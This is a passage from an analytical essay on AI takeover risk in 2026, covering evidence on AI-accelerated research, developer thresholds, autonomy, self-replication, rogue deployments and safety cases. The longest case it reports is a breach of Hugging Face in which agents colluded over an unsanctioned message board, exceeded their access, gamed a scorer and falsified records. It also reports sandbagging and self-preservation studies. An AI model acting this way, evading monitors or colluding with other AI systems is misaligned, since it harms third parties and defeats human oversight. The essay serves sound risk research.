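Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, and r measures how much harder. Over four decades, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Very roughly, that is five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, or an r of 5, even though ideas in the industry were getting much harder to find. We can't infer the value of r for AI software from this, but it does mean that rising research effort is not enough to show that a loop would fizzle out.

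The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. No one has a natural unit for intelligence, so it is hard to say whether its growth has been linear or exponential, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

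Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Whether the supply of chips would halt the loop is an empirical question, and the defenders' reply that there are plausible ways around the problem is fairly speculative. I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. But takeover doesn't require the extreme singularity that Thorstad rejects. A few years of unusually fast progress could be enough to produce dangerous systems, even if progress then levelled off, and most of his arguments are about whether growth can continue for a long time.

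### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI developers supply most of the evidence about their own research, and much of it measures activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Each engineer was also producing about eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Code is only one input to research, and some code matters far more than the rest.

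Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is more relevant to the question, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a task is also different from deciding which tasks are worth doing. The index measures automation under human direction, and even a score of 100% would not show whether progress would keep accelerating.

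Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speedup from AI, but one below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes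 METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

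Outsiders cannot check much of it either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Salvaggio is more suspicious, and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts free access to their models.

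One of METR's findings is consistent with a bottleneck. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated their productivity, as people often do in such surveys. But even if they were right, speeding up only part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this judgement.

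OpenAI has made similar claims, which have had less outside scrutiny. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

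OpenAI also scores its models on an RSI Index, which covers work such as debugging research systems and improving training methods. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a review on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, warns against reading Sol's score as 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights.

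AI appears to do much worse in independent tests of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, extra computing power and access to the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would for a conference.

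The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents could read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at choosing which ideas to spend time on and at abandoning those that had failed. Their own review tools identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly didn't fix them. Neither agent spent half of its budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

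Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were judging work on questions they had already answered themselves. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but both companies have since released stronger models. The study is still useful because it separates the labour of research from choosing what to work on, which the companies' figures tend to mix together. AI can do a great deal of the labour while remaining poor at the choosing, and a self-improvement loop with no human in it would need AI to do both well.

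The experiments closest to a true self-improvement loop are small. In one that Huxiu describes, a system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, with gains on tasks it had not seen before. Nobody showed that the later versions were better at making improvements, which is what matters for acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems have become better at producing their own updates in a few limited settings, but that no study establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

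There is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but very little evidence that the process can sustain itself. A doubling of pace could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a one-time gain from giving every researcher a good assistant. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether each new generation of models adds more to the pace than the last, with staff and computing power held fixed, and the companies don't publish the data for that.

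Some people who know the internal data are worried anyway. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations have been unreliable in both directions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

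### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of self-improvement that call for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would consider *Critical* reached if it had a research agent better than human scientists, or if models improved by a whole generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

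According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that it rates High. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is below that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High, but did not expect the company's extra monitoring to be enough when it mattered most.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with its historical rate. The other applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

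Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which it has discussed in terms of a factor of 2, and an early warning threshold. Whether it has crossed them is disputed. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at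 METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the dramatic acceleration threshold.

A threshold set at a factor of 2 depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well. METR's own estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could honestly report being on either side. Thresholds based on pace also give late warning, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as automating a particular team's work, could in principle give earlier warning. But it could miss AI that does 90% of everyone's work, which might speed up research a great deal without fully replacing any team.

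### What self-improvement adds to the risk of takeover

Self-improvement makes takeover more plausible mainly by changing the timing. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the ordinary pace of progress, and governments and companies need two years to prepare for it. They have two years to spare. If progress is twice as fast, the capability arrives in two years and they have no time to spare. If progress keeps accelerating, their estimate of when the capability will arrive becomes outdated while they are acting on it.

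Something like this is already visible on a small scale. METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October 2026, and during roughly the same period Anthropic finished training two more internal models. At double the old pace, as much progress happens during an 11-week review as used to happen in 22 weeks. Tests take time to design and run, laws take much longer, and AI may not be able to speed these up as much as it speeds up research.

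AI can also accelerate work on safety. If automated researchers found better ways to test and control AI systems as quickly as they made the systems more capable, a faster pace would not necessarily be more dangerous. But capabilities are easier to score than safety, and research on automated agents suggests that AI does best where success is easy to check. According to Huxiu, Pachocki has said that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly.

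Takeover does not require self-improvement, so evidence against an intelligence explosion lowers the chance of a sudden takeover more than the chance of a slow one. Someone fully persuaded by Thorstad should expect more warning before a takeover, but cannot conclude that there is no risk of one.

Self-improvement is not enough for takeover either, because a system that is extremely good at research may still have no tendency to seek power, or may be in an environment where it could not gain any.

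In this case, however, capability, propensity and environment partly overlap. A system that does AI research has to work inside an AI company, so automating this research supplies some of the opportunity for a takeover as well as the capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that such systems have insider-level access to the company's most sensitive code, data and models. They worry that someone who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence the development of later AI systems. A misaligned agent could do the same without outside help. It might, for example, alter the training data so that the next model shared its harmful goals, and people who relied on AI to check the work might not notice.

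Still, faster research might not supply every ability a takeover requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems against research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. A self-improvement loop could run quickly on narrow capabilities alone, because AI can test in minutes whether a new algorithm is faster. Persuading officials or running a power station gives slower and less certain feedback, and better algorithms may help less if the system lacks experience of the world. Self-improvement could fill the gaps in a system's abilities within months if AI research skills carry over to everything else. Otherwise, a system might be superhuman at machine learning and still lack much of what it would need to take power.

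## How far the systems of 2026 have the other capabilities

The other four capabilities on the UK's 2023 list are autonomy, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperation with other AI systems, and situational awareness. The UK Government Office for Science also thought a takeover would require some control over important systems, such as weapons or financial systems. Researchers can now measure autonomy and self-replication, which is one way to evade shutdown. The evidence on the rest is less complete, and the most informative evidence comes from an unplanned security breach.

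### Autonomy

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, since the model might finish a four-hour task in 20 minutes.

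To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. It has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable, even on tasks much shorter than its horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, for example, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

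In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's later figures were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 12-hour figure is about the last usable estimate. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so measuring it requires enough long tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that the best models still fail.

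The growth rate is uncertain too. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. METR's January figures gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later estimated about four months. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3-fold at the slowest of these rates, 8-fold at Anthropic's and 17-fold at the fastest.

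The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows a similar trend on different tasks. The best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40%. The length of cybersecurity task that models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025.

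All these tasks have clear goals, and most of them involve code. Uuk and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that skill at such tasks carries over to weapons engineering or manipulating people, although they find it plausible that it could. Software tasks also usually have no opponents. A system trying to gain power would face people who notice its actions and change their defences, and an average success rate on fixed tasks doesn't measure how well it would respond to those changes.

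In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could reliably complete only some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Horizons of several hours are consistent with this, because they are based on succeeding half the time, and "reliably" is a much higher standard. A route to takeover requires the higher standard if the system gets only one chance to disable its safeguards, but not if it can fail unnoticed and try again.

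### Evading shutdown and oversight

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test of self-replication, breaks the process into tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

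The UK AI Security Institute found that models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every stage. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, which is still far from negligible if it can try repeatedly.

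The tasks are also simpler than a real attempt to replicate, in which a model would need to avoid detection. The Institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had not seen any try spontaneously.

The results may also understate what models can do. The Institute does not always build custom tools to get the best performance out of a model, and it often cannot give the model extra training. The results cover only models released up to October 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

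An AI system could also evade oversight by running unnoticed inside the company that built it. METR calls this a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored these models.

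METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that agents would be able to make one substantially more robust within months.

This was the first attempt at such an assessment, and the companies had considerable influence over it. They could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is still notable, because METR depends on good relations with the companies and had little incentive to exaggerate.

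### Cooperation between AI systems

The clearest evidence of cooperation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. Each agent was a separate running copy of a model, and most were copies of one internal research model. They were supposed to work alone, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

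According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through channels they were not allowed to use, gained internet access, and compromised Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

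OpenAI also let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

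Besides exchanging tips, some agents looked for security flaws, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated the work. One agent gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own exercise. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

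The coordination was far from perfect. Agents duplicated each other's work, and some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. They also accepted goals from one another too readily. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The agents had the fairly mundane goal of passing the exercises by cheating, and many of the exercises may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Access and credentials were useful for cheating, as they would be for many other goals.

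The agents' written reasoning also showed that many recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly out of a general tendency to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part. Objections from a minority might have slowed the attack or alerted someone, but few agents were left to object. This is a disadvantage of relying on many copies of one model to check each other.

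It's harder to say how far this cooperation would extend. The agents were mostly copies of the same model, and all had to satisfy the same scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cooperation wasn't limited to one model. Systems from rival companies, with conflicting goals, might cooperate much less. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training models to work together, which suggests the tendency could vary with how a company trains its models.

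The agents in this incident also did a lot of work on falsifying the records of their actions, and the investigators found small, successful tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They still escaped people's attention for days. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

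Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what that activity meant. Evading oversight takes less skill when the overseers are looking in the wrong place, and testing the model alone would not have revealed that.

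The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They were not asked to judge its safeguards or to confirm its account of the breach, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. But they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which is much better evidence than outsiders usually get.

### Situational awareness

The most important part of situational awareness for takeover is recognising tests, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests.

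A useful measurement of this ability needs both the rate at which a model identifies tests as tests and the rate at which it mistakes ordinary tasks for tests. Identifying 80% of tests is impressive if the model mislabels only 10% of ordinary tasks, but if it mislabels 70% of them, it can barely distinguish the two. The rates also depend on how realistic the tests are, since almost anyone would notice a sufficiently artificial one.

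No pair of rates for recognizing tests seems solid enough to compare with the 60% for self-replication. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, but their discussion of loss of control doesn't include a figure. They reproduced two passages of reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model considered whether its task was a test. One of the tasks was deliberately unrealistic, so o3's suspicion was reasonable but doesn't reveal much about how well it would recognize a realistic one.

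In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and others tried to measure directly whether models can recognise that they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues gave the paper their lowest score for whether it measures what it claims to. Models may have seen public test questions during training, so a model could recognise a question from memory but be unable to notice that a new situation is a test.

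Another study may partly have measured general ability, because its scores for situational awareness were moderately correlated with scores on a general knowledge test. Uuk and colleagues gave their highest rating to a study by Phuong and others, which placed models in a controlled environment and found that they failed at tasks requiring situational awareness.

One harmful use of test recognition is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The UK AI Security Institute used a monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models sandbagging unprompted. It found no models that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

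That result is only partly reassuring. The monitor could catch a model that wrote down its intention, but it might miss one that didn't. Sandbagging was also harder to detect on difficult tasks, where monitors had trouble distinguishing it from honest mistakes. The few cases of changed behaviour don't show how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

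The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew a lot about their situation but still misunderstood it. They knew they were in an evaluation and had read about how its scorer worked. Many had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they concluded that the scorer would reject it because of how they got it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was using did not check how answers were obtained. The agents spent days attacking another company without improving their scores. Their partial awareness was enough to make them dangerous, though a better understanding of the scorer might have made them less dangerous in this case.

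### Control over high-impact systems

Control over important systems depends largely on what people connect AI to, so the evidence consists of counting connections.

The UK AI Security Institute examined 27,899 public listings of MCP servers, which are connectors that let AI systems use outside tools. It identified more than 1,000 that focused on finance and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Servers at the lower levels only let an AI system do things such as read and analyse data, while those at the top two let it take actions such as trading or transferring assets. The top two levels made up a growing share of new listings between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest rise in the final month.

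A listing shows only that somebody offers a tool. The Institute did not check whether the tools worked as described, and the listings don't show how many people use them, how much money passes through them, or whether a person has to approve each payment. They also leave out private connections, which probably include those at large banks. An agent that can trade from one customer's account is far from able to control a financial system, though thousands of such agents making the same mistake might disturb one.

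The data covers only finance and ends in mid-2025. No comparable count exists for weapons, power grids or other critical systems.

The Hugging Face incident shows that AI systems can gain control of more than they are permitted to. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though nobody had granted them that access. An inventory of what AI systems are allowed to control would have left this cluster out.

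### Grading the evidence

The many studies vary greatly in quality. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, choosing the eight properties because writers on loss of control have treated them as necessary for it. Their review covered only active loss of control.

For each study, they considered three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity* is whether the study measures the property it claims to measure. A test of deception, for instance, might really be measuring whether a model follows instructions to play a role.
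- *Content validity* is whether it covers the whole property. Persuading volunteers in one short debate is only a small part of persuasion.
- *External validity* is whether the results would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in real use.

Three of the authors separately scored each kind of validity as reasonable, as calling for caution, or as insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with even one "insufficient" score counted as speculative evidence. Otherwise, a study with mostly "caution" scores counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with at least two "reasonable" scores counted as strong evidence. They then combined the studies of each property.

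| Property | Evidence for | Evidence against | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2 weak, 1 speculative | – | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 weak | – | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 weak | – | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 weak | – | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weak | – | Weakly plausible |
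| Situational awareness | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 1 strong, 2 weak | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible |

The coin-collecting agent is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because it learned a goal that worked only in training. The ExploitGym agents were attempting reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend.

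The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarises these grades and is not an estimate of probability. Two equally likely dangers would get different grades if one were much easier to study, and Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may get a lower grade because its complicated causes make it hard to study. They also did not try to calculate how the eight properties would work together.

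The self-preservation studies show why the grades are low. One study put 16 models in invented crises where they faced shutdown, and some took harmful actions to prevent it. But the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so it is unclear whether those models were trying to preserve themselves or just solving the problem they were given.

The evidence on replication is rated "speculative", which is slightly misleading. Under the scoring rules, evidence gets that rating when studies conflict, as the two studies here did. The negative one was the original RepliBench paper from spring 2025, in which models fell short of what replication would require. In more recent RepliBench results, models still haven't solved the last stages, but the rise to over 60% means the original paper is now a weaker reason for doubt.

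The verdict on situational awareness seems to contradict the International AI Safety Report, which described models as regularly recognising tests. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that a model has real knowledge of itself and isn't relying on memorised material, while the report described what models visibly do. The looser standard may be more relevant to takeover, because a model that recognises tests from memory can still behave differently during them, at least when the tests are familiar.

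The grade for situational awareness is also the least stable. When Uuk and colleagues tested stricter and more generous scoring, it ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible, and it was the only grade that switched between implausible and plausible. Strategic deception stayed at least weakly plausible throughout. Stricter scoring changed most of the other grades to speculative.

All three raters agreed on 60% of their 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. This is reasonable for a subjective exercise, though they gave "caution" so often that some agreement would have happened by chance. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. Even so, no study provided strong evidence that models have any of the eight properties.

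None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues doubt that studies of the most dangerous properties ever could, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would risk letting it escape. The grades also cover only systems up to mid-2025, which were more than a year old by late 2026.

### What changed after February 2026

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) said that a loss of control would require AI systems to use several capabilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. It found that this degree of integration and robustness was "beyond current systems". Models had shown simple versions of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

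That is compatible with the conclusion of Uuk and colleagues, because it can be weakly plausible that models have several abilities separately even if no model can combine them.

The Hugging Face incident weakens the February judgement about integration. Over several days, and without anyone directing them to, the agents combined long-running work, cooperation and hacking skill to break into real companies' systems. The incident also provides some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lack.

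The agents showed less evidence of robustness. Activity on the message board fell sharply as many agents, including the main coordinators, reached the end of their runs. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on the day its monitoring raised an alarm. People had a clear way to regain control and used it, so this was not a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a deviation, the mildest degree. The agents were also working towards a score on an exercise, and we don't know how well they would have withstood a determined attempt to shut them down if they had needed to.

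One incident can show that something is possible, but not how often to expect it. The main model was unusually persistent, was never meant for release, and ran with reduced safeguards. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and their users may not have better safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did one of the outside investigators in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), who added that it might be the last one people get.

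| Capability | Status in 2023 | Evidence by 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6; at least 16 for an early Claude Mythos Preview | Tasks are mostly well-defined software work, and too short for the best models |
| Evading shutdown or oversight | Best model succeeded at under 5% of 11 replication tests | Over 60% by summer 2025; small rogue deployments plausible by early 2026 | Models struggled with the last stages of replication, and rogue deployments would not have been robust |
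| Cooperation with other AI systems | Listed by the UK government, with no agreed measure | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and 700 joined an attack | Mostly copies of one model with a common aim |
| Situational awareness | Listed by the UK government, with no agreed measure | Models sometimes identify tests, but careful studies up to mid-2025 lean against deeper self-knowledge | No trustworthy rate of test recognition, and memorisation may explain part of it |
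| Control over high-impact systems | Described by the UK government as necessary, with no count | Growing share of new finance tools let AI carry out transactions; agents gained unauthorised access to company systems | Little is known about actual use, or about sectors other than finance |

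## Arguing from missing capabilities to low risk

The gaps in what AI systems can do are a common reason for thinking that takeover is unlikely. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm would require. In full, it goes like this:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. Good tests would reveal C if the system had it.
3. The tests do not reveal C.
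4. Nothing will give the system C before the next test.
5. Therefore, the risk from this system is low for now.

The conclusion covers one system until its next test, so even perfect tests of today's models can't show that takeover is unlikely in general.

### Inability as one kind of safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied it to AI and sorted the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds. They illustrated these with a robber who might steal a diamond:

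- *Inability:* the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no monitoring and plenty of computing power.
- *Control:* the robber is in jail. The system might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness:* the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intended.
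- *Deference:* the head of the security company says the diamond is safe. AI advisers with a good record of judgement vouch for the system.

Clymer and colleagues thought developers could already make inability arguments, and that these could be very strong but would not work for much more capable AI. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, could probably also earn money online and use it to run copies of itself. AI companies are trying to build systems that useful, so if they succeed, they will lose this argument for safety. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments, which also depend on a system's abilities staying below some level.

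*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges critics' worry that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. After analysing the crash of a British military aircraft, the RAF Nimrod MR2, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would make reviewers look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case for each AI system, so that regulators consider arguments for and against the system's safety before deciding.

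### Routes that the testers did not foresee

The most detailed example of an inability argument concerns cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from a specific danger, such as a technical person with no security expertise using AI to find flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses safe exercises that stand in for the real attack and measures how well people of different skill levels do on them. If the AI system cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that it does not make this kind of attack much more likely.

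Nobody can list every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ones, on the assumption that a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. That assumption is reasonable for human attackers, but AI abilities are uneven, so a system may be excellent at a difficult step and bad at an easy one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests can understate the danger when a model gets stuck on a step that a person could easily do for it.

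Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for entirely new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This part of their approach does not rely on the system being incapable of such attacks. They admit that the harm might come faster than anyone could respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. These problems are worse for takeover than for cybercrime, because a bank can recover from a new kind of fraud and learn from it.

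Capability tests also provide very little evidence about routes to takeover that require little capability, such as people gradually handing authority to systems they can't do without.

### What a failed test shows

Developers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once. It is harder to show that a model lacks one, because a failure has several possible explanations.

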